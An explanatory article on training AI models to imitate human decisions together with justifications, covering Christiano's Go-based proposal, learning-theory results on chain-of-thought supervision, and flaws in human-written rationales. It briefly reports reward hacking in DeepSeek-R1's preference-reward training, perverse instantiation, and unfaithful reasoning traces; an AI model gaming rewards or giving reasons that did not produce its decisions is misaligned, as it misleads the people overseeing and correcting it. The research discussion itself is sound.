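# Making human justifications learnable as targets for imitation learning

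## Training an AI on human decisions and the reasons given for them

Imitation learning trains an AI model to reproduce what a demonstrator did, without needing a separate score for success. The demonstrator is usually a person, and the demonstrations usually record only decisions, such as the move a player chose or the label an annotator picked. But people can often say why they made a decision, and a model can learn to produce those reasons, the person's *justification*, along with the decision. This is meant to help the model decide better and to make its mistakes easier to find.

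The reasons people give for their decisions do not always make good training material. People write them for other people, who can fill in what is missing, so a model that copies them word for word may learn little more than how an explanation sounds. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the reasons, or how people produce them, so that a model can learn from them.

### Imitating a decision

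Much ordinary machine learning is imitation, even when it isn't called that. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a neural network to imitate human players of the board game Go. They took 28.4 million positions from games people had played online and adjusted the network to make the human's move in each position more probable. On positions held out of training, it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time. The game records contained the players' moves but not their reasons.

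A language model does the same thing with text. It writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), one at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything before it. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Suppose one example pairs a situation $x$ with a human decision $y$, and $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

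$$\mathcal{L}(y) = -\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with its current parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the least likely tokens add the most to the loss.

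Averaged over the demonstrator's choices, this loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrator's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses this to show that fine-tuning on demonstrations amounts to matching the expert's whole distribution of responses. If seven in ten strong players would defend in some position and three would attack, a model that minimizes the loss defends with probability 0.7, and it also makes the players' mistakes as often as they do.

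Reinforcement learning works differently: the model tries outputs of its own, and training makes the ones that score well more probable. In its simplest form the difference is small on paper. For a move $a$ in position $s$, the two updates to the parameters are

$$\text{imitation: } \Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta} \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement: } \Delta\theta \propto r \, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

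A human chose the move in imitation learning, while the program chose it in reinforcement learning, where $r$ is $+1$ if the program went on to win and $-1$ if it lost. Silver and colleagues used the imitation update first, then the reinforcement update.

### Adding the reasons

To train on reasons as well, a developer puts the justification $z$ into the target. With the justification first and the decision after it, the loss becomes

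$$\mathcal{L}(z, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|z|} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

Adding reasons to the training data changes what the model is mostly trained to predict. If a Go move takes two tokens to write and the comment on it takes sixty, the comment supplies 60 of the 62 terms in the loss. The loss also weights every token equally, so in "that group is dead", the word "dead" counts as much as "that", although only "dead" bears on the move.

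There is a second complication. During training, the model predicts the decision with the human's justification in front of it. In use there is no human justification, so the model has to write its own, and the probability of a decision becomes

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

A model might choose moves very well after correct comments and still play badly because its own comments are wrong. A version of this problem appeared early in imitation learning with ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving. The human drivers never strayed far from the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back onto it.

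### Christiano's 2016 proposal

Christiano proposed training on reasons in 2016, as part of a series of posts on how to keep AI systems under human control. Arbital's *Imitation and justification* (Arbital was a website for explanatory articles) takes Go as its example and has three steps:

1. Each time the human makes a move, the human also gives a justification for it.
2. The AI learns to reproduce the moves and the justifications together. Christiano added in parentheses that the justifications "might have to be adjusted in order to be learnable".
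3. When the AI has to move, it produces a move and a justification, and then throws the justification away.

He meant the method for arbitrary tasks, not just games. The post doesn't specify whether the justification comes before or after the move. If it comes after, it cannot influence that move and can only have helped by changing the parameters during training.

His examples require some knowledge of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is normally safe for good once it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that can never become safe is *dead*. Strong players leave dead stones on the board, since capturing them early usually wastes a turn. A model that learns from game records therefore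 has to infer that a group is dead largely from moves that nobody makes, whereas a commentator can point it out.

The other example is the *ladder breaker*. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every step, until the group reaches the edge and can't escape. If the fleeing side has a stone close to the path, the chase fails, and a move that puts a stone there is a ladder breaker. Reading a ladder can mean looking fifty or more moves ahead, but even amateurs manage it because nearly all of those moves are forced. Players who can both see how the chase would end have little reason to play it out. When they don't, the game record shows a stone in a distant part of the board but no ladder. Christiano thought it would be quite difficult to learn about ladder breakers from such games, and much easier with someone pointing them out. Silver and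 colleagues avoided the difficulty by computing the outcome of ladders separately and giving it to their network as an input.

The first benefit Christiano claimed was faster learning. Without reasons, the model has to discover a lot of hidden structure by itself, and he compared justifications to the commentary that human students get from their teachers. A rough calculation makes the claim plausible. A choice among the 361 points on a Go board carries at most about 8.5 bits of information, and far less when the move is easy to predict. A sentence of commentary can carry more, and it can state the very fact that is hard to infer from the moves. This only helps if the model can connect the sentence to the stones on the board.

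He also expected the AI to be easier to understand and correct. If it plays badly because it treats a live group as dead, the justification may contain that very mistake, and a person can then fix the mistake and not just the move. (Someone has to keep the text for this to work, although the AI's play does not need it.)

The remaining benefit Christiano claimed is that the AI's behaviour would be less inhuman. This depends on how one defines imitation. In one version, an evaluator tries to distinguish the human's behaviour from the AI's, and reasons would help it penalise complicated actions that serve no purpose a human would claim to have. Christiano gave arguments for all of this but no experiments.

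Every so often, the AI would write down a move and a justification without acting on them, a person would supply their own for the same situation, and the AI would learn from the comparison. The post does not assume that this happens in a separate training phase. Christiano also sketched a variant with two AI players, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes a move and justifies it, Bob criticises the justification, and the two argue. Each player tries to behave as a human would in the same role, and nobody judges who won. Sometimes a human takes one of the roles to provide an example. In normal operation the exchange stops as soon as Alice has proposed a move, so Bob only helps with training.

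Rewarding the AI for actions that people approve of would avoid this extra work, but Christiano worried about perverse instantiation, in which a system earns approval in a way that the people giving it never intended. An AI that only tries to imitate a human has little reason to look for such tricks. He did not put great weight on this advantage, since he suspected that practical approval-based systems would not have serious trouble with perverse instantiation either.

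### Imitation can be harder than the task

This approach is safer, but its key challenge, according to Arbital, is that imitating a human may be harder than solving the problem at hand. A Go program can find a strong move by searching thousands of continuations that no person would consider. To imitate a person, it has to predict which of several sensible moves that person would pick, as well as their blunders.

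Justifications seem to make this worse in one respect. A player in Go has at most 361 moves to choose from, but countless ways to word the reason for one. Some reasons also rest on things the model has no access to, such as a game the player once lost. A model that could have copied the move alone may fail to copy it together with its explanation.

Christiano returned to the problem in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* and wrote that he did not expect it to get radically harder as AI systems become more capable. He hoped the human could help by working in a way that is easy to imitate, an idea he developed in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, but he was unsure when that would be enough.

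### Learnable, useful and faithful

Christiano made the remark about adjusting justifications in a single parenthesis and did not define "learnable" there. The word can make three questions that need separate answers look like one.

One question is whether the learner can produce such reasons correctly on new inputs. In Go, that means writing "that group is dead" about groups that are dead, in positions outside the training data. A low training loss does not show that the learner can do this, because a model can lower its loss by memorising comments or picking up their phrasing. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this risk for reasoning tasks. Human-written solutions may be terser than the model's own reasoning, or different in style, and raising their probability can then lead to superficial imitation or memorisation.

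Another question is whether producing the reasons improves the learner's decisions. The natural test is to train the same model twice on the same examples, changing only the target. *MUSE* (2026) does this for scientific problems with two open models of 32 billion parameters. One version of each model learns to go straight from the problem to the solution, and the other learns to write a rationale in between. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) similarly compares training on a rationale followed by the answer with training on the answer alone. It measures both accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), and a model could improve on one while getting worse on the other.

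The reasons may also no longer explain the decision. A justification can accurately describe the position and match what a good teacher would have written without having influenced the choice of move.

A kind of justification is *learnable* if the learner can produce it correctly on new inputs after a feasible number of examples, and *useful* if learning to produce it improves the learner's decisions. An individual justification is *faithful* if it states what produced the decision. Justifications could have one of these properties without the others. A model could learn to write "this is a legal move" beside every move without error and play no better for it. Or it could play better after writing text that no human can interpret, because the extra tokens leave room for intermediate computation. A model could also describe dead groups accurately while its moves depend on patterns unrelated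 to the description.

To speed up learning, justifications must be learnable and useful, but people don't need to be able to trust them. Faithfulness matters when people want to correct the program's play by correcting its justifications. If the program writes that a group is dead but moves for some other reason, correcting that sentence may not change how it plays. An adjustment that makes justifications easier to learn could therefore speed up learning, as Christiano wanted, without making the program transparent.

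### Reasoning without human reasons

Practice has moved towards the 2016 proposal in one way, since leading language models now write out step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The answer depends on this text in roughly the way that the decision depends on $z$ in the loss above. But the source of the text has changed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the model o1 and credited large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching it to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason, and that they can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond.

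The Chinese company DeepSeek gave much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a model called R1-Zero, its researchers deliberately skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations. They suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could find, and they argued that copying human examples caps a model's performance at the level of those examples. Their procedure was to sample 16 outputs for each question and give each output $i$ a reward $r_i$, based on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format. They then compared each reward with the rest of its group:

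$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made outputs with a positive $A_i$ more probable and outputs with a negative $A_i$ less probable. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The model's average accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

This is strong evidence that a capable base model can learn to reason well without human reasons to copy, at least where a program can check the answer. Human reasons may still be useful, though. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the researchers began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, then applied reinforcement learning. They also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable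 but slightly reduced performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the developers of the Qwen3 models followed much the same order, using imitation to establish the form of the reasoning and then reinforcement to improve the judgement. In such training, demonstrations of reasoning give the model a starting point, and most of the later improvement comes from text the model wrote itself.

The approach is less reliable when no program can check the answer. For general requests, *DeepSeek-R1* used rewards from other models, one of which was trained to score helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The researchers used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement stage, because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model learns to score well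 without doing what its developers wanted, which is close to the perverse instantiation that imitation was supposed to avoid.

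## How intermediate steps can make a hard task learnable

Christiano's argument that reasons speed up learning was informal. Since 2025, learning theorists have made parts of it precise by comparing two learners that train on the same inputs. One sees only the final answer for each input, and the other also sees the intermediate steps.

Seeing the steps can reduce both the number of examples a learner needs and the computation needed to find the right rule from them. These gains don't always come together. A few hundred answers may be enough data to identify one rule out of trillions, but the learner may have no way to find that rule except by trying them all.

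### A rule applied over and over

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, introduced the setting that most of this theory uses. A *next-token rule* $f$ reads a string of tokens and returns one more token. Starting from an input $x$, the rule's output goes onto the end of the string, the rule reads the longer string, and so on for $T$ steps:

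$$z_1 = f(x), \qquad z_2 = f(x, z_1), \qquad \dots, \qquad z_T = f(x, z_1, \dots, z_{T-1})$$

The last token, $z_T$, is the answer, and the tokens before it are the steps. The same rule applies at every step, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token it writes. Similarly, when a player reads a ladder in Go, the forced moves are the steps, and the answer is whether the group escapes.

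The true rule belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidates. The learner receives $m$ random inputs, each with either the answer alone or the whole trace $z_1, \dots, z_T$. In both cases, it is tested only on its answers. It succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its answers are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs.

The number of examples this takes depends on how rich the class is. For a finite class, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues proved that $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ examples are enough, with or without the steps. This bound applies to any neural network on a real computer, because the network has finitely many possible settings, but it is too loose to be of much use. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ can be up to about 11 billion.

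The VC dimension $d$ is a finer measure that also works for many infinite classes. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. Learning a single step takes on the order of $(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon$ examples. The theorists then ask how many more examples learning takes when the answer comes after $T$ steps.

### Fewer examples

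Joshi, Vardi and colleagues proved that, when every token is 0 or 1, a learner that sees only the answers needs at most about $T$ times as many examples as it would to learn one step, and that some classes require that many. When the learner also sees the steps, the factor falls from $T$ to at most $\log T$. A trace of $T$ steps gives $T$ examples, each pairing the string so far with the next token, so the learner can test a candidate rule on $mT$ known strings from $m$ traces. Without the steps, the learner doesn't know which strings the rule passed through, and each input has up to $2^T$ possible continuations. The bounds depend on the logarithms of these counts, $mT$ and $2^T$.

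In April 2026, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining $\log T$. With the steps visible, the number of examples needed is at most

$$m \le \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $c$ depends on the class of rules but not on $T$. From answers alone, they showed that the number can grow with $T$ at almost any rate between constant and linear. The rate only has to be non-decreasing and to satisfy $r(T_1 + T_2) \le r(T_1) + r(T_2)$, which covers $\log T$, $\sqrt{T}$ and most other rates one would think of. So the steps save a great deal for some classes and little or nothing for others.

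One family of rules in their proof shows where the saving comes from. Each rule has its own secret sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the beginning of that sequence, the rule returns the sequence's next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the secret sequence begins with $T$ zeros followed by $T$ random bits, and the inputs are strings of between 1 and $T$ zeros. Given $i$ zeros, the rule produces the next $T$ bits of the sequence one at a time, and its answer is the last of these, bit $i + T$. Each answer therefore reveals one random bit, which doesn't help with the other $T - 1$ inputs. With $T = 1{,}000$ and all inputs equally likely, the learner needs about 3,900 answers to reduce its expected error to 1%.

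The full trace for $i$ zeros contains bits $i+1$ to $i+T$, which include the answers for all shorter inputs. A learner trained on full traces therefore has to guess only on inputs longer than the longest one in its training data. About 50 examples reduce its expected error to 1%, whether $T$ is a thousand or a million.

Later work closed most of the gap between the number of examples needed to learn a trace and the number needed to learn a single step. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, train several predictors on random resamples of the traces and choose each token by majority vote. For binary tokens, this takes on the order of $(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon$ examples, the same as for one step. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had already reached the lowest possible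 number, but with a computationally intractable method.

The vote matters because a single predictor that fits every training trace can need $\log T$ times as many examples in bad cases. A single predictor has to be right at all $T$ steps, but the members of a vote can fail at different steps as long as most of them are right at each one. With this recipe, 16 voters are enough for 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.05$.

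### How much one example can rule out

A trace contains more information than an answer, which matters for Christiano's proposal, but counting by $T$ misses this difference. For a finite class, the bound from Joshi, Vardi and colleagues is the same with and without intermediate steps. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure the extra information directly in *CoT Information*.

Let $h_*$ be the true rule and $h$ a wrong one, where each rule now determines both the steps and the answer for every input. Their *chain-of-thought information* is based on how often the two rules look identical:

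$$I(h_*, h) = -\ln \Pr_x\left[\,h \text{ and } h_* \text{ give the same steps and the same answer on } x\,\right]$$

For a whole class $\mathcal{H}$, $I(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest value of $I(h_*, h)$ among the rules whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It describes the bad rule that is hardest to detect. The number of examples that suffices is then

$$m = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

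In the proof, a bad rule fits one random example with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, so it fits $m$ of them with probability at most $e^{-m I(\varepsilon)}$. There are at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all $m$ examples is at most $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-m I(\varepsilon)}$, and the formula gives the $m$ at which this bound falls to $\delta$. With answers alone, the same argument has roughly $\varepsilon$ in the denominator instead of $I(\varepsilon)$. Seeing the steps therefore changes the number of examples required from about $d/\varepsilon$ to $d/I(\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the size of the class, here $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$.

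Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 candidate rules for when a ladder works. The rules differ in which stones they count as ladder breakers, and only one is right. Ladders seldom decide the next move, so each wrong rule changes the player's move in only 1% of positions. Learning the right rule from the moves then takes about $\ln(1{,}000)/0.01 \approx 690$ examples, ignoring constants and the confidence term.

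Now suppose the player also comments on the ladders on the board, including those nobody will play out, and that each wrong rule would lead to a different comment or move in half of all positions. Then $I = -\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$, and about $6.9/0.69 \approx 10$ examples are enough. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 990 examples without the comments and 15 with them.

The saving depends on the comments distinguishing *every* seriously wrong rule from the right one. If just one of the 999 wrong rules leads to the same comments as the right rule, and differs only in the move it gives in 1% of positions, $I$ drops back to about 0.01. A matching lower bound in *CoT Information* implies that fewer than about 300 examples would then have at least a 5% chance of failing to rule out that wrong rule. True comments don't help if they would be equally true under the wrong rule.

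At one extreme, the steps are unrelated to the answer, so $I$ is no larger than without them. At the other, every trace states the entire rule, so $I$ is infinite and one example is enough. $I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, so under these assumptions the steps cannot increase the number of examples needed.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty checked the predictions in two simulations. One used finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol, move between a few internal states and then accept or reject the string. The steps were the states the machine visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning the machine's answers perfectly would take about 600 times fewer examples with the steps, and in the simulation it took between 100 and 1,000 times fewer. The other simulation applied a simple rule to the last eight bits for 16 steps.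 The predicted reduction was sixfold and the observed one about fivefold. The measure seems to predict the size of the gain well, at least in toy problems where one can compute it, and the gain varies greatly from task to task.

### Less computation

The parity problem shows the computational gain more clearly. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if the bits in a hidden subset of positions have an odd sum. Each intermediate step adds the next bit from those positions, going left to right, and records only whether the running total is odd. If the bits in those positions are 1, 1 and 1, the steps are 1, 0 and 1, and the last step is the answer.

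With inputs of 100 random bits and a hidden subset of 50 positions, there are about $10^{29}$ possible subsets, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}| \approx 67$. Any two subsets give different answers on half of all inputs, so the answer-only bound is about $67/0.69 \approx 96$ examples. Adding the running totals barely changes this bound. Typically some wrong subset differs from the right one only in its last position, so its totals match the true ones until the final total, which is wrong half the time. This leaves the hardest bad rule as hard to detect as before, so $I$ is still 0.69 and the bound is still about 96.

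The number of examples needed does fall, but the bound doesn't show this because it treats every wrong subset as if it were as hard to rule out as the worst one. Each change between consecutive totals equals one hidden bit. The learner can find that bit's position by checking which of the 100 input positions matches the change in every example. A wrong position matches all $m$ examples with probability $2^{-m}$, and 17 examples are enough to find all 50 positions with 95% confidence. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This needs random inputs and totals that always follow the same order.

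The running totals reduce the number of examples from 96 to 17, but they reduce the computation by much more. With them, the learner makes fewer than 100,000 single-bit comparisons. With answers alone, a guess that has 49 of the 50 positions right agrees with the true answers half the time, the same as a guess that has none right, so a learner that improves its guess one position at a time gets no signal that it is close.

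Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, works by gradual improvement and has this problem. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that, without intermediate supervision, networks with gradients of reasonable size need exponentially many steps of gradient descent to do appreciably better than chance. The average gradient is almost the same whichever subset is hidden, so tiny errors in computing it outweigh the difference. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Kim and Suzuki extended the result to finite sets of examples. They also pointed out that it holds for particular, adversarially chosen errors in the gradient, so it is somewhat weaker than it sounds.

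Kim and Suzuki then proved that a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn any such parity in one gradient update when it trains on the steps. The steps combine the hidden bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. During training, the model receives the correct earlier steps, as it does with the loss for justifications. When it had to generate its own steps, it could still learn parity in a logarithmic number of updates if it used extra data to check whether the steps were sound.

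Gaussian elimination can still learn parity efficiently, because each answer is a linear equation in the unknown subset. This schoolbook method for solving such equations needs on the order of 100 examples and a million operations here. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes the same point before proving that gradient descent with a little noise fails. If a fraction of the answers are wrong at random, however, elimination fails too, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method exists. Joshi, Magen and colleagues showed that a learner given running totals can still find the subset efficiently when each step goes wrong with some fixed probability below one half.

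They also trained four-layer transformers on noiseless 100-bit inputs with 50 to 90 hidden positions. When trained on the running totals, the networks reached 100% accuracy on new inputs.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues found a similar gap for a much broader class of problems than parity. In their class, each step computes a new bit by multiplying each of the last $d$ bits by a fixed weight and returning 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. If the learner sees the steps, each one gives it an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming can solve all the inequalities in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a power of the problem's size. If the learner sees only the final answers, it doesn't know the intermediate bits, so it can't write the inequalities down.

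A better method of learning from answers alone won't get around this unless some widely held assumptions in cryptography are false. Repeating such a rule can reproduce the behaviour of a circuit of simple gates, so a method that learned efficiently from answers alone could also learn those circuits. That would contradict, for example, the assumption that nobody can efficiently invert RSA encryption. On the order of $d^2$ examples would determine the answers well enough for any number of steps, so the obstacle is not a lack of data.

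The same paper describes a class of rules that can run any computer program up to a given length. With full traces, a learner can learn such a program in time polynomial in the program's running time. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the program's length and hardly at all on how long it runs. This is the most favourable result for training on steps, because it means that a short procedure that takes a very long time to carry out can be learnable from a modest number of worked examples.

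### What the theorems assume

The basic setting assumes that the learner sees every step and that the steps come from the process that produced the answer. It also assumes that the learner can represent the true rule, so some candidate rule reproduces every trace exactly. Human justifications usually violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

*CoT Information* makes a weaker assumption about where the steps come from. It assumes only that each candidate rule determines both the steps and the answer, so the steps don't need to feed into the answer. A comment that didn't cause the move, and so isn't faithful, could therefore speed up learning, provided that different ways of choosing moves go with different comments.

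That work also has an *agnostic* version, which drops the assumption that any candidate fits the data. The learner picks the rule that gets the fewest examples wrong, where an example counts as wrong if either the steps or the answer fail to match. The measure of information becomes

$$\tilde{I}(\varepsilon) = \inf_h \left[R^{\text{steps}}(h) - R^{\text{steps}}_*\right]$$

taken over the rules whose answers are at least $\varepsilon$ worse than the best available. Here $R^{\text{steps}}(h)$ is the fraction of inputs on which rule $h$ gets the steps or the answer wrong, and $R^{\text{steps}}_*$ is the lowest such fraction in the class. The number of examples needed grows as $1/\tilde{I}^2$.

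This version loses the guarantee that steps never hurt. Suppose some candidate gives every answer correctly, but no candidate can reproduce the steps of even one example. Every candidate then has an error of 100%, $\tilde{I}$ is zero, and the learner has no reason to prefer the right one. It would do better to ignore the steps, even though they are correct, and learn from the answers alone. Replacing them with steps the learner can produce would restore the benefit. This is probably the closest the theory comes to Christiano's remark about adjusting justifications.

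*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) relaxes a different assumption, that the rule always returns the same token for the same string. Language models sample each token from a probability distribution, so a trace shows only the sampled tokens, not their probabilities. In this version, the learner estimates the probability that the final token is 1, with error measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

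Here, though, for some artificial classes, learning from traces takes arbitrarily many times more examples than learning one step to the same accuracy, and learning from answers takes arbitrarily many times more than learning from traces. Traces need more examples than a single step because small errors in the probabilities add up over the trace. In general, learning from traces requires no more examples than learning a single step to an accuracy $T$ times stricter.

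Steps keep their advantage over answers in a more natural case, where the probability of the next token depends on a weighted sum of the last $d$ tokens. For $T = d^2$ steps, Doron-Arad and colleagues found that about $d/\varepsilon$ traces are enough, whereas learning from answers takes about $d^2/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The difference is roughly a hundredfold when $d = 100$. Polynomial-time learning is also possible from traces, but not from answers alone if learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe.

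The traces in all these results come from a single rule. Joshi, Magen and colleagues studied what happens when several sources solve the same problems correctly but by different steps. In their parity experiments, the task was still learnable when the traces added up the bits in different orders, but the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the hidden subset. With one fixed order, that number stayed almost flat.

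Other mixtures can destroy the computational advantage. The paper proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that two sources can be enough to do this if each supplies the traces for a different part of the inputs. The learner can imitate each source on the inputs that source covered, but it can't work out which source to imitate on a new input, even if it knows who wrote each training trace. It can still write one candidate trace per source, and one of them will almost always be right. An unlabelled mixture of several sources can be just as hard to learn from when every source covers all the inputs, even though a small set of traces from any one of them would be enough. Collecting traces in rounds avoids the problem if each batch comes from a single source and the learner chooses the inputs.

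The authors left open how much of the benefit remains when traces are missing steps. The automaton simulations give a partial answer for a favourable case. When the learner saw only the first part of each list of states, it still had most of the information.

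## Why human justifications often fail as training targets when copied as written

People explain a decision to get someone else to understand or accept it, so they leave out whatever that person doesn't need. The learning theorists mostly assumed a learner that sees every step of the process that produced the answer. A justification that omits some of those steps can be true and well written but still be a bad target for imitation.

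### Steps left out

Suppose a Go commentator writes, "Black cuts, so the corner dies." There may be eight moves between the cut and the capture, which a decent club player can work out without help. A step that the author omits because a human reader can supply it is a *didactic shortcut*. Training on this sentence pushes a model to make "dies" more probable right after "the corner", before it has written any of the eight moves. If the model can't compute those moves internally, it can still lower its loss by learning that commentators often write "dies" after "cuts", but it will then write the same thing about corners that live.

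Leaving out the steps can turn an easy task into one that gradient descent can hardly learn, as happens with parity. Human solutions to olympiad problems skip many steps that readers are expected to fill in, which probably helps explain why fine-tuning directly on them has worked badly.

### Things the learner cannot see or does not know

A doctor writes, "I admitted her because she looked pale," but the learner only has the lab results, which don't show whether a patient is pale. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain set of results look pale, and the doctor admits 80% of the pale patients and 20% of the rest, or 38% overall.

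If a model is trained only on the decisions and always picks the more likely one, it sends all these patients home and matches the doctor 62% of the time. A model trained on the reasons as well writes "she looked pale" about a random 30% of the patients and admits those. It matches the doctor only 55% of the time, and it has learned to report observations it never made. This happens even though the doctor's reason was true and caused the decision.

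Justifications also make poor targets when they rely on knowledge the learner lacks. If a lawyer notes that a clause fails "for the usual reasons" and the learner doesn't know those reasons, the learner can pick up the phrase but not when it applies.

### No record of search, doubt or correction

Human justifications often leave out the guesses their writers rejected. A programmer might spend an hour ruling out the database and the cache, then write only, "The timeout came from an unclosed connection." In five hundred notes like this, the first cause named is always the real one. A model that imitates them will name a cause in its first sentence and carry on as if it were correct. If its first guess is right 40% of the time, it will have no example to follow in the other 60%, because none of the notes show someone dropping a guess. ALVINN, a neural network trained to steer by imitating human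 drivers, had the same gap in its training data, because people who drove well didn't show it how to recover from steering errors.

### Remarks that are true of almost any case

The justification "This move strengthens Black's position" is true of most reasonable moves. If it holds for 95% of the moves strong players make and 90% of the moves they reject, then knowing it is true of a move raises the odds that the move is the right one by a factor of only 1.06, or about 0.08 bits. The model still has to learn to predict every token of the sentence, so it mostly learns the wording.

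In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted by hand 1,221 explanations from CoS-E, a widely used collection in which crowd workers explain the answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. About 44% neither added background knowledge nor gave away the answer. One worker, explaining why a person would like a large house, wrote "This word is most relevant".

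### Reasons that restate the answer

A player defends a group and explains, "I defended because the group needed defending." Once the model has written "I defended", the move follows with a probability close to 1, so the loss on the move is tiny. But the model has to produce the word "defended" before it has written any reasoning, which is as hard as choosing the move directly. A developer who watches the loss on the moves would therefore see an improvement even though the model is no better at choosing them.

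Another 45% of the CoS-E explanations gave away the answer and added nothing else. To the question of where to find a cheap book, with "discount store" as the right answer, a worker wrote "discount shop retail shop". The method of collection matters a great deal here. ECQA, a later collection for the same kind of questions, asks for reasons for and against every option. In a trial with 120 questions, raters found useful background knowledge in 86% of the ECQA explanations and 30% of those from CoS-E. (They also thought that 83% of the ECQA explanations gave away the answer.)

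Scientists also often leave their reasoning implicit, as *MUSE* notes. It used a series of models to extract problems, solutions and rationales from scientific papers, and a check of 300 records found that the rationale was clearly distinct from the solution in only about 15.5% of them. Some of the overlap may come from the extraction. *MUSE* then used another model to rewrite the records so that the rationale and solution were separate.

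### Differences between writers

Anna explains Go moves by counting how many empty points a group has left, and Ben explains them by comparing territory. A weak learner that trains on both may write, "White has three empty points left, so the left side is worth more." Each half resembles the training data, but neither writer made that inference. A stronger learner can use the first few words to identify the writer's style and continue in it. It still has to choose the approach that suits the position, and the data may only show how often each person wrote.

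Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* that two people can correctly explain the same answer in quite different words. When other researchers wrote new explanations for CoS-E questions, their wording overlapped very little with the originals, though the poor quality of the originals may be part of the reason.

People also write justifications differently depending on the answer they are justifying. In the e-SNLI dataset, people say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then explain their choice. They often explain "neither" with a counterexample, such as "Not all babies are blonde." When Yao and colleagues gave the human explanations to models trained without explanations, accuracy on the "neither" cases fell by more than 40%. They suspect that the counterexamples and negations misled the models, but they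 did not test this separately.

### Reasons constructed after the decision

The defects so far concern what people write down. People may also be wrong about why they decided as they did.

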